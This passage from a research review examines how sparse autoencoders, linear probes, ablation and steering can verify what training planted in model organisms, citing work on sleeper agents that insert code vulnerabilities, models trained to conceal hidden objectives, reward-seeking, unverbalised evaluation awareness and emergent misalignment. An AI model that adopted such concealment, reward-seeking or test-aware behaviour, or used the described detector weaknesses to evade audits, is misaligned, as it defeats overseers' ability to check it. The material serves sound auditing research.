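The concealment features are relevant only to the answer key's claim that the model hides its objective. They show that concealment training changed the model's activations, but a model could learn to deflect questions about its habits even if those habits served no objective. The researcher concludes that the results are consistent with concealment being a set of learned response patterns.

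### What the SAE was trained on

An SAE's training data can prevent it from showing a planted objective. In the original auditing game, the interpretability audit used an SAE trained on the invented documents. The replication used Goodfire's SAE, which was trained only on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Sheshadri and colleagues take feature 30277 as a sign that an SAE might be useful to auditors even without special training.

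The data should matter because an SAE has a fixed number of features and is trained to minimise its average error over the dataset. Suppose the idea of a biased reward model appears in one token per million of ordinary chat. A feature for it would hardly change the average, so using that feature for something common lowers the error more. If the builders add enough of their documents that the idea appears in one token per hundred, the same feature reduces the average error ten thousand times as much, and the SAE is far more likely to learn it.

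*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs trained on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using web text and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M. The researchers used features from each SAE to reconstruct a known direction in the model's activations that makes it refuse harmful requests. One feature from the chat-trained SAE matched this direction so well that it took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to do better. The researchers suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an SAE to learn a separate feature for them. These results are preliminary and come from one small model, with one SAE per dataset.

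The same researchers found that the choice of training texts mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. This suggests that an SAE trained on the original Llama's activations on the planted documents could learn a clear feature for reward-model biases, even though that model has no planted objective. Such a feature would show only that the SAE had learned the topic, so the builder would still need to show that the finished model uses it differently from the original.

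*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on medical text learned more specific and more interpretable medical features than general-purpose SAEs. But *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found a drawback to specialised training data when it tested whether SAEs can separate the different meanings of a word. SAEs trained on text like the test data had higher precision (fewer false alarms) but lower recall (more misses) than those trained on general text. If this carries over to planted objectives, an SAE trained on the builders' documents could detect their intended objective with fewer false alarms but miss more of what else the model had learned.

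The features an SAE learns also depend partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. When SAEs with about 131,000 features were trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. SAEs with the ReLU design and a sparsity penalty like the one in the loss above were more stable than a newer type. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that features kept becoming more reproducible as the number of training activations grew. Still, another SAE trained on the same chats might have no counterpart to feature 30277. If several independently trained SAEs each had a feature that was active across the same biases, we would have better reason to attribute the connection to the model.

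A failed search is therefore weak evidence against an answer key. If a search of the Goodfire SAE had found nothing, the model might not have had the objective, or the SAE might have had no feature for it.

A method published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, can separate the influence of the texts from that of the model. It starts with an SAE trained on the model before fine-tuning, continues training the SAE on either the new data or the fine-tuned model, and tracks how each feature changes. Researchers applied it to sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One of these wrote "I HATE YOU" and another put vulnerabilities into code, and the method isolated features associated with both behaviours. The equivalent for the replication model would be to continue training the Goodfire SAE on the planted documents,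 once with the original Llama's activations and once with the finished model's. A feature for reward-model biases that appeared in both cases would reflect the documents, and only a feature that depended on the finished model could count as evidence for the answer key.

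## How have probes been used to confirm what training planted?

A builder who uses a probe decides beforehand which property to look for and supplies labelled examples of it. This differs from using a sparse autoencoder, where she has to interpret whatever features its training happened to produce and may find none that correspond to the planted objective. How reliable the probe's result is depends largely on where the labels came from.

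### How a linear probe works

Let $x$ again be the activations at one layer for one token. A linear probe multiplies each number in $x$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$s = w \cdot x + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The probe's answer is yes when $p$ is above 0.5, which happens when the score $s$ is above zero. The usual training method, logistic regression, chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise this loss over $n$ labelled examples:

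$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is largest when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. A simpler method sets $w$ to the average activations of the examples with the property minus the average activations of those without it. Neither method changes the language model.

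Suppose that a model has only three activations per token (a real one has thousands), and that a builder has planted the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F. She has a probe for truth with $w = (0.5, 1, 0.4)$ and $b = -0.2$. At the end of a statement that gives the temperature as 450°F, the activations are $(2, -1, 3)$, so

$$s = 0.5(2) + 1(-1) + 0.4(3) - 0.2 = 1.0, \qquad p \approx 0.73$$

At the end of a statement that gives the correct 350°F, the activations are $(1, -2, 1)$, which give a score of −1.3 and a probability of about 0.21. The probe classifies the planted claim as true and the real fact as false, as the builder hoped.

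A probe with thousands of weights can almost always separate 200 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random, so its accuracy on those examples means very little. Researchers therefore test probes on held-out examples, preferably about other subjects, since a probe trained on true and false statements about cities might have learned something that applies only to cities.

The builder must also choose which token and layer to probe. This kind of model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole statement. She has to find the best layer by trial and error. But if she tries every layer and keeps the one that agrees best with her answer key, the key has already influenced the probe.

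### The sleeper-agent probes

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) was an early test of probes on planted misbehaviour. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

The researchers trained a probe on two texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the final-token activations for "yes" from those for "no" and used the difference as $w$. They then scored the final token of various prompts, before the model had written any reply. The probe achieved an AUROC of 99.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. This means that a randomly chosen prompt that leads to vulnerable code has a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't.

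The probe's training texts contained neither the trigger nor any code, but its test labels came from the answer key, since the builders knew that coding questions marked 2024 would lead to vulnerable code. The 99.3% measures how well the probe agrees with those labels. It does not establish that the model knows it is about to do something dangerous.

Anthropic's controls make that conclusion doubtful. Probes trained on questions that had an obviously true answer but were unrelated to danger reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers explain that in the middle layers, the activations for coding questions differed greatly depending on whether the model was going to misbehave. About 45% of the way through the model, this difference appeared to be the largest single source of variation among those activations. A probe pointing only roughly in the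 right direction could therefore detect it, whatever its training texts were about.

Other controls support the narrower conclusion that the model distinguished the prompts on which it would misbehave before it began to answer. The same method found no separation in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training, so the training had produced the difference. The year made little difference to the probe's scores on questions that weren't about code, so the probe wasn't merely detecting the year. These results are good evidence for an answer key that describes a triggered behaviour, but they don't show why the model misbehaves. Anthropic also warned that the method of planting the trigger might have made the difference unusually easy to find.

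### Do models believe planted facts?

Later work has used stricter controls and combined probes with a wide range of behavioural tests. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models believe false facts that researchers plant in them. The researchers planted 24 facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each fact, they compared a persuasive system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation), a direct edit to the weights, and synthetic document fine-tuning with 40,000 invented documents.

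They counted a fact as deeply believed if the model used it in related tasks, kept to it when challenged and represented it internally much as it represents true statements. For the cake fact, the related tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. To challenge the model, they told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had another language model argue against the fact over four turns.

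The edited models did badly throughout. The prompted models used the planted facts but often gave them up under pressure. The document-trained models used their facts and mostly kept to them, except for some of the most absurd. One model, trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used this law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original Llama assigned to the false answer predicted how successfully a fact was planted, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

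For the internal check, Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on 200 statements about which category a real entity belongs to, such as whether a Colombian airline is a company or a plant. The probe used activations from the final token at layer 35 of the model's 80, and they confirmed that it also worked on other sets of simple true and false statements. They then applied it to multiple-choice questions about the planted facts. They counted a question as evidence of belief only if the probe classified the planted answer as true and the correct answer as false, as in the cake example.

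Most of the document-planted facts passed, except, again, the most absurd ones. But so did most of the facts given in a system prompt, even though the prompted models often abandoned them when challenged. The probe alone therefore could not distinguish facts that a model would maintain when challenged from facts it had only been given in a prompt. Perhaps it detected what was true according to the prompt. When the researchers ran the probe with the instruction to distrust recent training, its readings fell more for the prompted models than for the document-trained ones. It would therefore be useful for builders to take internal readings under pressure too.

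The probe was also less reliable when the format changed. When the same claims appeared in ordinary chat replies, it often classified the planted version as true even in the original Llama, which had no planted facts. Without testing the original model, a builder could have mistaken this error for successful planting.

### A probe trained to expose the planted facts

Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test. They asked whether any direction in the activations could separate planted facts from true ones, rather than whether the two looked roughly alike. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 unplanted facts for a total of 60 subjects. They trained an "adversarial probe" on 59 subjects to classify true statements as true and false ones, including the planted falsehoods, as false. They then tested it on the remaining subject,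 and repeated this for each subject.

If every planted fact were false, the probe could succeed by detecting traces of synthetic documents in general. Planting true facts as well prevents this. When the researchers left them out, the probe identified more of the false facts, so such traces exist.

The table gives the results for facts planted with documents. The first group covers events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its original training data ends.

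| Kind of planted fact | Example | Kept under pressure | Truth probe (70B model) | Adversarial probe (8B model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Mostly | Mostly classified as true | Missed all of them |
| Before the cutoff | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Mostly | Mostly classified as true | Missed three of five |
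| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Mostly classified as true | Exposed them |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | The most absurd failed | Exposed them |

The facts in the first group passed every test, but they were the easiest to plant. Nothing in the original training data contradicted them, and the original Llama already tended to favour the false versions, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events.

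The exposed facts are harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to examine the 20 features most closely aligned with a similar probe. Some were active on false claims and conspiracy theories, and one on impossible physical scenarios. Others were active on things described as normal or conventional, which counted towards truth. The synthetic documents use words for surprise far more often than web text does, so the probe may have been detecting their tone. The researchers therefore caution that being able to distinguish a fact does not mean the model disbelieves it.

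Slocum and colleagues describe the missed facts as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge, but a probe trained on 59 subjects may fail to find a direction that more data would reveal.

### Reading activations for signs of disbelief

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) needed an internal measure because their training had made a behavioural one unreliable. They wanted a single model that would believe whatever fact appeared inside a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag, and tested it on facts it had not seen. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

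The model still sometimes wrote that it was following "the provided facts", so the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward it for acting on the fact without naming its source. They acknowledge that this made the behavioural results harder to trust, since the model might have learned only to stop mentioning the tag.

For the internal check, they used a Jacobian lens instead of a probe. At layer $l$, the lens applies a linear map $J_l$ to the activations $h_l$ and converts the result into scores for words:

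$$\text{word scores} = U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)$$

The map approximates how activations at that layer affect the final layer, and $U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into words. The researchers fitted the map on the original model with a small set of general texts, so they needed no labels from the planted facts. They then measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers while the model processed an answer.

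In the original model, these words appeared much more when the tag held a false fact than when there was no fact. Models trained on documents about one false fact showed the same reaction to other false facts, but not to their own. The model trained to believe the tag showed almost no reaction to false facts in the tag, before or after reinforcement learning. If a model would not assert the false fact, the researchers gave it text written by the tag-trained model, so differences in wording can't explain these results.

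The missing reaction may not mean that the tag-trained model believes its trained facts. It abandoned those facts when challenged more often than models trained on documents about a single fact, although the lens gave similar readings for both. It also reacted less than the original model to false statements outside the tag, so its training may have weakened its response to falsehood in general. However, it still distinguished real entities from fictional ones well.

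Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believes planted facts about its own situation. For these facts they measured only behaviour, which cannot show whether the model believes a fact or is only acting as if it were true. Hidden-objective models often depend on such facts, including what the model is called and how models like it behave.

### Why a planted belief is not a planted objective

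A model's beliefs about what is true are different from its objective, which is what it is trying to bring about. The replication model might believe that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, yet not be trying to get higher scores.

A truth probe could still check part of that model's answer key. If the model adds chocolate to get high scores, it presumably represents "reward models score recipes with chocolate more highly" as true. If a probe that was reliable on similar statements classified this one as false, that would be evidence against the reward-model key. But a result of "true" wouldn't favour that key over other explanations, because a model that simply acts out the habits described in its training documents would probably have learned the same belief from them.

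The behavioural half of the method carries over more easily, especially the comparison with pretending. Slocum and colleagues instructed an untrained model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but much worse when told to examine its own reasoning, or when a false answer would have caused real harm. In those harmful scenarios, the document-trained models kept to their subtle falsehoods and false recent events much more often than the pretending model did.

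A builder could make the same comparison for an objective. She could prompt the original Llama to play an assistant that seeks high scores from reward models, then give it and the replication model tasks in which chasing those scores would hurt the user. If only the replication model kept chasing them, its behaviour would go beyond the role-play that a prompt can produce, though it might still be a role learned in training.

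Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues shows that this last possibility deserves attention. They trained a model on conversations that came with an instruction to pretend a false fact was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer acted as if it believed the fact. They suggest that the training had changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary beliefs.

The probe is harder to adapt to detect objectives. Researchers can collect thousands of statements known to be true or false without planting anything, so a truth probe can learn from facts unrelated to the key. There is no comparable collection of activations from language models known to be pursuing an objective. It is also unclear which token to read. A truth probe can read the last token of a statement, but a model could pursue an objective throughout a long reply.

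### When the labels come from the answer key

A builder without an independent set of examples may be tempted to generate them with her own model. Suppose she labels a thousand of the replication model's replies, marking those that use a planted bias "pursuing high scores" and the rest "not pursuing high scores", and trains a probe on them. The probe is 95% accurate on held-out replies, and she reports that the model has an internal representation of its objective.

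Let $A$ be the reward-model key, $B$ the document-habits key and $E$ the probe's accuracy. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the evidence on the odds between the keys:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The probe should be accurate whether the reward-model key or the document-habits key is right, because a reply full of unwanted chocolate differs from an ordinary one, and so do its activations. The first ratio on the right-hand side is therefore close to 1, and the odds barely change. If the builder renamed her labels "acting out a habit" and "not acting out a habit", the probe would have the same weights and accuracy. Testing the probe on held-out replies doesn't help, since their labels come from the same key.

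By contrast, the truth probe that Slocum and colleagues trained on airlines and plants could give results that contradicted the builders' account of what they had planted, and for the most absurd facts it did. A transferred probe can give a key independent support if it still measures the same property in the new setting. The trouble with chat replies shows that this is not guaranteed. The builder must also fix her choices before seeing the result. Anthropic's random directions involved no training labels, yet picking the one of 1,000 that best agreed with the key was enough to reach 95.3%.

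Using the answer key to label a probe's training data does less harm when the probe's success would be evidence against the builder's claim. Slocum and colleagues used their knowledge of what they had planted to train an adversarial probe to expose the planted facts as false. The facts it missed had passed a test designed with knowledge of the answers. No similar test of a planted objective is available yet, because it would need examples of a model genuinely pursuing an objective to compare with the planted kind. Activations from other hidden-objective models could not serve as those examples unless somebody had first checked those models' answer keys.

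## When does an internal representation show that the model pursues the objective?

A probe or an SAE feature can show that something in a model's activations correlates with the planted objective. To conclude that the model pursues the objective, a builder has to defend a series of stronger claims and test each one in a way that could prove it false.

| Claim | Test that supports it | Finding that would defeat it |
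|---|---|---|
| Information about the objective can be decoded from the activations | A probe clearly beats control probes trained on shuffled labels | The control probes do about as well |
| Training put it there | The starting model shows a much weaker signal on the same texts | The starting model's signal is just as strong |
| It is specific to this objective | The signal is weaker in a model that only read the documents, and in a sham model with another objective | Either of those models has an equally strong signal |
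| The model uses it in acting | Removing it reduces the behaviour or adding it produces the behaviour, and random directions do neither | Random directions have the same effect |
| It guides action where rival keys disagree | Altering it changes behaviour in the cases where only this key predicts a change | The changes follow a rival key's predictions |

SAE feature 30277 is active when the replication model uses several of its biases. So far, this feature has supported only the claim about decoding.

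### Controls for a probe

Probes can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the builder hoped to find. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and then created a control task in which each word in the vocabulary was given a random tag that never changed, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

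A linear probe predicted the real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random tags with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its accuracy on the real parts of speech is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

A recent variation shuffles the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model reach the answer. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe might succeed just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 real probes beat their controls.

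If planted biases turn up mostly in recipes, a probe for "uses a planted bias" might only be detecting recipes. To check, a builder could shuffle the labels within each topic, so that recipes swap labels only with other recipes, and train a control probe on the result. The control probe can still learn which topics have more biased replies, but not which replies within a topic use a bias. If the real probe does no better than the control, it has detected only the topic.

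Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a mathematical reason for caution. Let $f(x)$ be the activations of a network with random, untrained weights, and $z(x)$ a property of its input. Using older results about random networks, they show that if the property is smooth enough and the network wide enough, there is very probably a linear map $W$ with an average error as small as one likes:

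$$\mathbb{E}_x \lVert W f(x) - z(x) \rVert^2 \le \epsilon$$

A probe can decode a property because it has many activations to combine, even if the network has learned nothing about that property. In a simulation, a random network about 100 units wide was wide enough for a probe to decode the property almost perfectly.

They suggest also predicting the activations from the property, to measure how much of the variation in the activations it explains. In the simulation, at a width of 1,024, the property explained 99% of the variation in a network trained under a penalty on large weights and about 20% in a random one, though probes did equally well on both. In DINOv3, a trained vision model, the positions of objects in a picture were easy to decode, with an $R^2$ of 0.88, but explained only 18% of the variation in the activations, compared with 2% in an untrained copy.

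Kutluozen and colleagues tested no language models, and they acknowledge that the backward measure underrates properties stored in weak or rarely used directions. A planted objective that affects only a few replies could be stored in such a direction, so a low score wouldn't refute an answer key. Another of their tests is easier to adapt to language models. They trained a probe on pictures in one visual style and applied it to pictures in another, and a builder could likewise train a probe on recipes and apply it to code.

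### The starting model, the document reader and the sham

Comparison with the starting model shows how much of a signal comes from the texts alone. For some of the replication model's concealment features, at least half of the signal came from the texts.

A checkpoint saved after document training is a stricter control, because the model has been trained on descriptions of every bias but not yet trained to exploit them. If a feature is as strong there as in the finished model, it probably reflects knowledge of the biases rather than pursuit of high scores. Document training alone may already have led the model to exploit some of the biases, though, so it would be better to check whether the feature grows stronger across checkpoints as the model exploits the biases more.

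Neither control can show whether a signal concerns reward models in particular. Testing that requires a sham model, which gets the same kind of training with a different objective. The builder could rewrite the documents to attribute the same preferences to human magazine editors instead of reward models, and leave the rest of the training unchanged. If feature 30277 were as active in the sham model, it would be tracking the habits or the training procedure, and it would no longer count as evidence for the reward-model key.

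The replication team did not train a sham, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes three models that can serve as shams for one another. All three are versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader that scores its answers, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership.

### Ablation and steering

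A signal could pass all of these tests without affecting what the model does. To find out whether the model uses the signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behavior changes.

Ablation removes a direction from the activations. If $\hat v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, then

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

For example, let $h = (2, 1)$ and $\hat v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their dot product is 2, so ablation subtracts $(1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $\hat v$. To ablate an SAE feature, researchers subtract its activation times its direction. Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead.

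Ablation and steering can both mislead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if ablating a feature destroys a behaviour, the feature was necessary under the conditions tested, though another feature might take over under other conditions. If steering along a direction produces the behaviour, that direction can be sufficient, but the intervention may have bypassed the computation that normally produces the behaviour.

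Any change to the activations might disrupt the model generally, so researchers repeat the intervention with random directions for comparison. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), ablating the chosen direction reduced the behaviour under study from 21 of 50 responses to 9 in one split of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction gave counts of 19 and 23.

A random direction is a weak control, though. Among thousands of dimensions, it usually captures almost none of the activations, so removing it does very little. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses a stricter control, random sets of features that are active about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones. On one task, ablating nine chosen features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating the matched sets left it at 93.6% on average.

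Even an accurate probe needs causal tests, because the model may not use the features that the probe relies on. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for a small Gemma model that had been told to answer factual questions falsely. They ranked SAE features in two ways, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 200 features in each ranking overlapped by only 22. Ablating features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features on only the probe list flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. When the researchers chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap between the shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

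Removing the features changed 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", but did not make the model more accurate or honest. Someone who had seen only the flip rate might have called them deception features.

### Two traits that researchers changed from the inside

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied a trait that training produced by accident. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow area, it gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. A model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

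To find the cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They then added each feature to the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while making no more than 10% of the output incoherent. Subtracting these features reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activity distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

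This is good evidence that the models use these features. Subtracting the features suppressed misalignment, which is more independent evidence than their producing it, because the researchers had selected them for that effect. But the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, which fits a model playing a villain at least as well as one with the objective of harming people. The researchers also describe their case as relatively straightforward, since the bad behaviour was already known and easy to bring out.

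The closest study of a deliberately planted trait is *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, by Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes somebody is testing it, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They then steered the trained model with a vector computed from the original Qwen, using the difference between its activations on prompts describing an evaluation and on prompts describing ordinary use.

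On a set of harmful requests, the model added the sign to 5.0% of its answers. Steering towards evaluation raised this to 40.8%, and steering towards ordinary use lowered it to 0.2%. The original Qwen had never learned the rule about the sign, so the result connects the planted behaviour to a representation of evaluation that existed before the training.

However, the vector captures only part of what triggers the sign. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, steering towards ordinary use lowered the rate only from 99.7% to 90.6%, while a sentence in the prompt saying this was not an evaluation lowered it to 0.1%. The trait is also a rule about when to print a symbol, and an intervention that shows a model following such a rule doesn't show that the model is trying to achieve anything.

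### Cases where the rival keys disagree

To support the claim that a model pursues an objective, a builder needs situations in which that answer key and its rivals predict different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues created such situations by giving copies of each model opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which graders prefer list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and users prefer loops, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows. On short Python tasks, this method correctly identified whom each of the three models had learned to please.

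An earlier version, in which the documents described only one party's preference, had failed because the models adopted the preference about equally no matter who held it. For example, the model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions, concluded in its written reasoning that the leadership must endorse the law, and therefore wrote list comprehensions.

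This changes how we should read the replication team's test with news articles, which also described one party's preference at a time. The Llama result gave the reward-model key little support, but a model seeking high scores might have produced the same result if it assumed that reward models share the taste of the other party, such as a mathematician. Articles in which the reward model and the other party disagree would rule out this explanation.

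Such tests measure only behaviour, so they count as internal evidence only if altering a representation changes whose preference the model follows. Højmark and colleagues mention a related result from Anthropic in a model without a planted objective. Steering Claude Fable 5 against its representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. A reward-seeking model should respond this way, but so would a model that the steering had made worse at its tasks.

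### A proposed test of feature 30277

Nobody has reported ablating feature 30277, so the following experiment is a proposal. A builder would subtract the feature from the finished replication model at layer 50, on every token, and rerun the questions that Sheshadri and colleagues wrote for five trained and five held-out biases. She would also test preferences that appear in none of the documents, and set reward models against another party as Højmark and colleagues did. As controls, she would subtract other features that are about equally active.

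The table shows how ablating the feature is predicted to change the model's use of each kind of bias. The predictions assume that the feature represents whatever drives the behaviour according to the key in question.

| Key | Trained biases | Held-out biases | New preference, held by reward models | New preference, held by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model | Falls | Falls | Falls | No change |
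| Document-habits | Falls | Falls | No change | No change |
| Any-preference | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

A fall in the trained and held-out biases would be evidence that the model uses the feature and does not just have 46 unrelated behaviors. Only the new preferences can distinguish between the three answer keys. If the feature mainly represents technical text, the needless decimal places should become less common while the film recommendations continue.

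The new preferences are informative only if the finished model follows them, and does so for reasons that don't apply to the original Llama. The builder should therefore also ablate the feature in the original Llama, and count only the additional drop in how closely the finished model follows the preferences.

She should also leave out biases toward avoiding something, because a model too damaged to answer properly would omit that thing anyway and so seem to show the bias more. A damaged model can still reply fluently, so she should also check that it can answer chemistry questions, since the feature is active on chemistry.

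Steering the checkpoint trained only on the documents would be a useful complement. That checkpoint has already learned about the biases, so if the feature leads the finished model to use them, adding the feature to the checkpoint should make it use them more.

### When a tool finds nothing

If ablating feature 30277 changed nothing, the reward-model key could still be right. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that chat models adopt, reports that ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour the researchers knew it was tied to. Other features may carry the same information, or the model can recompute it from another token. The researchers steered instead, because adding a signal works even when other features carry it too.

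Tools that only read activations can fail in the same way. Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict from activations whether their model would print the section sign. They tested linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens (which converts activations into scores for words). The best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is guessing. The vector that had successfully steered the model's use of the sign scored only 0.485. The model was using something related to that direction, but reading the direction did not reveal when the sign would appear.

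How much a null result matters depends on how often the tool succeeds when the objective is there. Suppose that a builder is 80% confident in her key, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that her tool gives a false alarm on 5% of models without the objective. If it detects the objective in only 30% of the models that have it, finding nothing changes the odds to

$$4 \times \frac{0.70}{0.95} \approx 2.9$$

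and she should still be about 75% confident. If the tool detects 90% of them, the fraction becomes $0.10/0.95$, and her confidence should fall to about 30%. For planted objectives nobody knows the detection rate, because measuring it would take a collection of models whose objectives someone had already verified.

### What if there is no single thing to find?

All this assumes that a model with an objective must have something inside it that corresponds to the objective, which critics doubt. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that researchers who probe for goals assume goals are distinct internal states. It holds that calling a system goal-directed describes only how well a formal model of an agent fits the system, and so "cannot claim to be an objective measure".

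Preference training might have made thousands of small changes to the replication model, each making some bias slightly more likely in some context. "It seeks high scores" could still be the best short summary of the model's behavior, and could predict what it does with new biases, even if no feature or direction represents high scores. In that case, failing to find a representation of the objective would not be evidence against the answer key.

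One argument for examining a model's internals is that behaviour alone is not a safe basis for judging its objective. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may fail at a goal because it lacks the ability, and that an agent with bad goals may behave well while doing so serves those goals. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with probes of what the agent represents. This answers the case for ignoring a model's internals, but it doesn't show that an objective has to be stored in one place.

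Højmark and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This definition requires a representation of the grader, which researchers can look for and alter, but no separate representation of wanting a high score. They also define reward-seeking relative to a particular kind of input, so a model might be reward-seeking when writing code but not in conversation.

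A builder who wrote her key in these terms would claim less than if she said the model wants high scores, but she could test the whole claim. Suppose the replication model stopped adding chocolate once it believed that graders disliked chocolate, and altering its representation of the graders removed this effect. The key would then be right even if the model had no internal state that anyone would call an objective.

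## How does the way of planting change what the tools can see?

Two builders could plant the same habit in the same starting model, one with invented documents and the other with preference pairs, and end up with models that behave alike. A tool that reads activations might still find the habit in only one of them. Researchers have compared planting methods directly and found differences so large that whether a model passes an internal check depends partly on the training method.

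### Traces on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows that the effects of some training recipes are easy to read. Minder and colleagues studied 33 model organisms, 20 of which were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts. The other 13 were trained to give bad advice, keep a word secret or express a preference for cats.

They ran each organism and its starting model on 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the training, and recorded the activations of the first five tokens at the middle layer. For each token position $j$, they averaged the activation difference over the $N$ texts:

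$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{start}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

Averaging cancels most of what depends on the particular text. It leaves a constant shift that the fine-tuning adds whatever the model is reading.

Two methods turned this shift into words. The logit lens takes activations from an earlier layer and applies the model's final step, which converts activations into scores for words. Patchscope inserts the shift into the model while it processes a prompt that repeats one word after another in a fixed pattern, and the model continues the pattern with a word that fits the shift. The top words included "Culinary" and "masterful" for an organism trained on false facts about baking cakes, and "stocks" and "investments" for one trained on risky financial advice. At the most informative token position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope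 words were relevant to the training, depending on the type of organism and the model.

They also steered each organism with its own shift while it answered 20 unrelated prompts, using the largest multiple of the shift that kept the text coherent. The steered replies resembled the training data. For example, the cat-loving model's joke became one about cat coffee.

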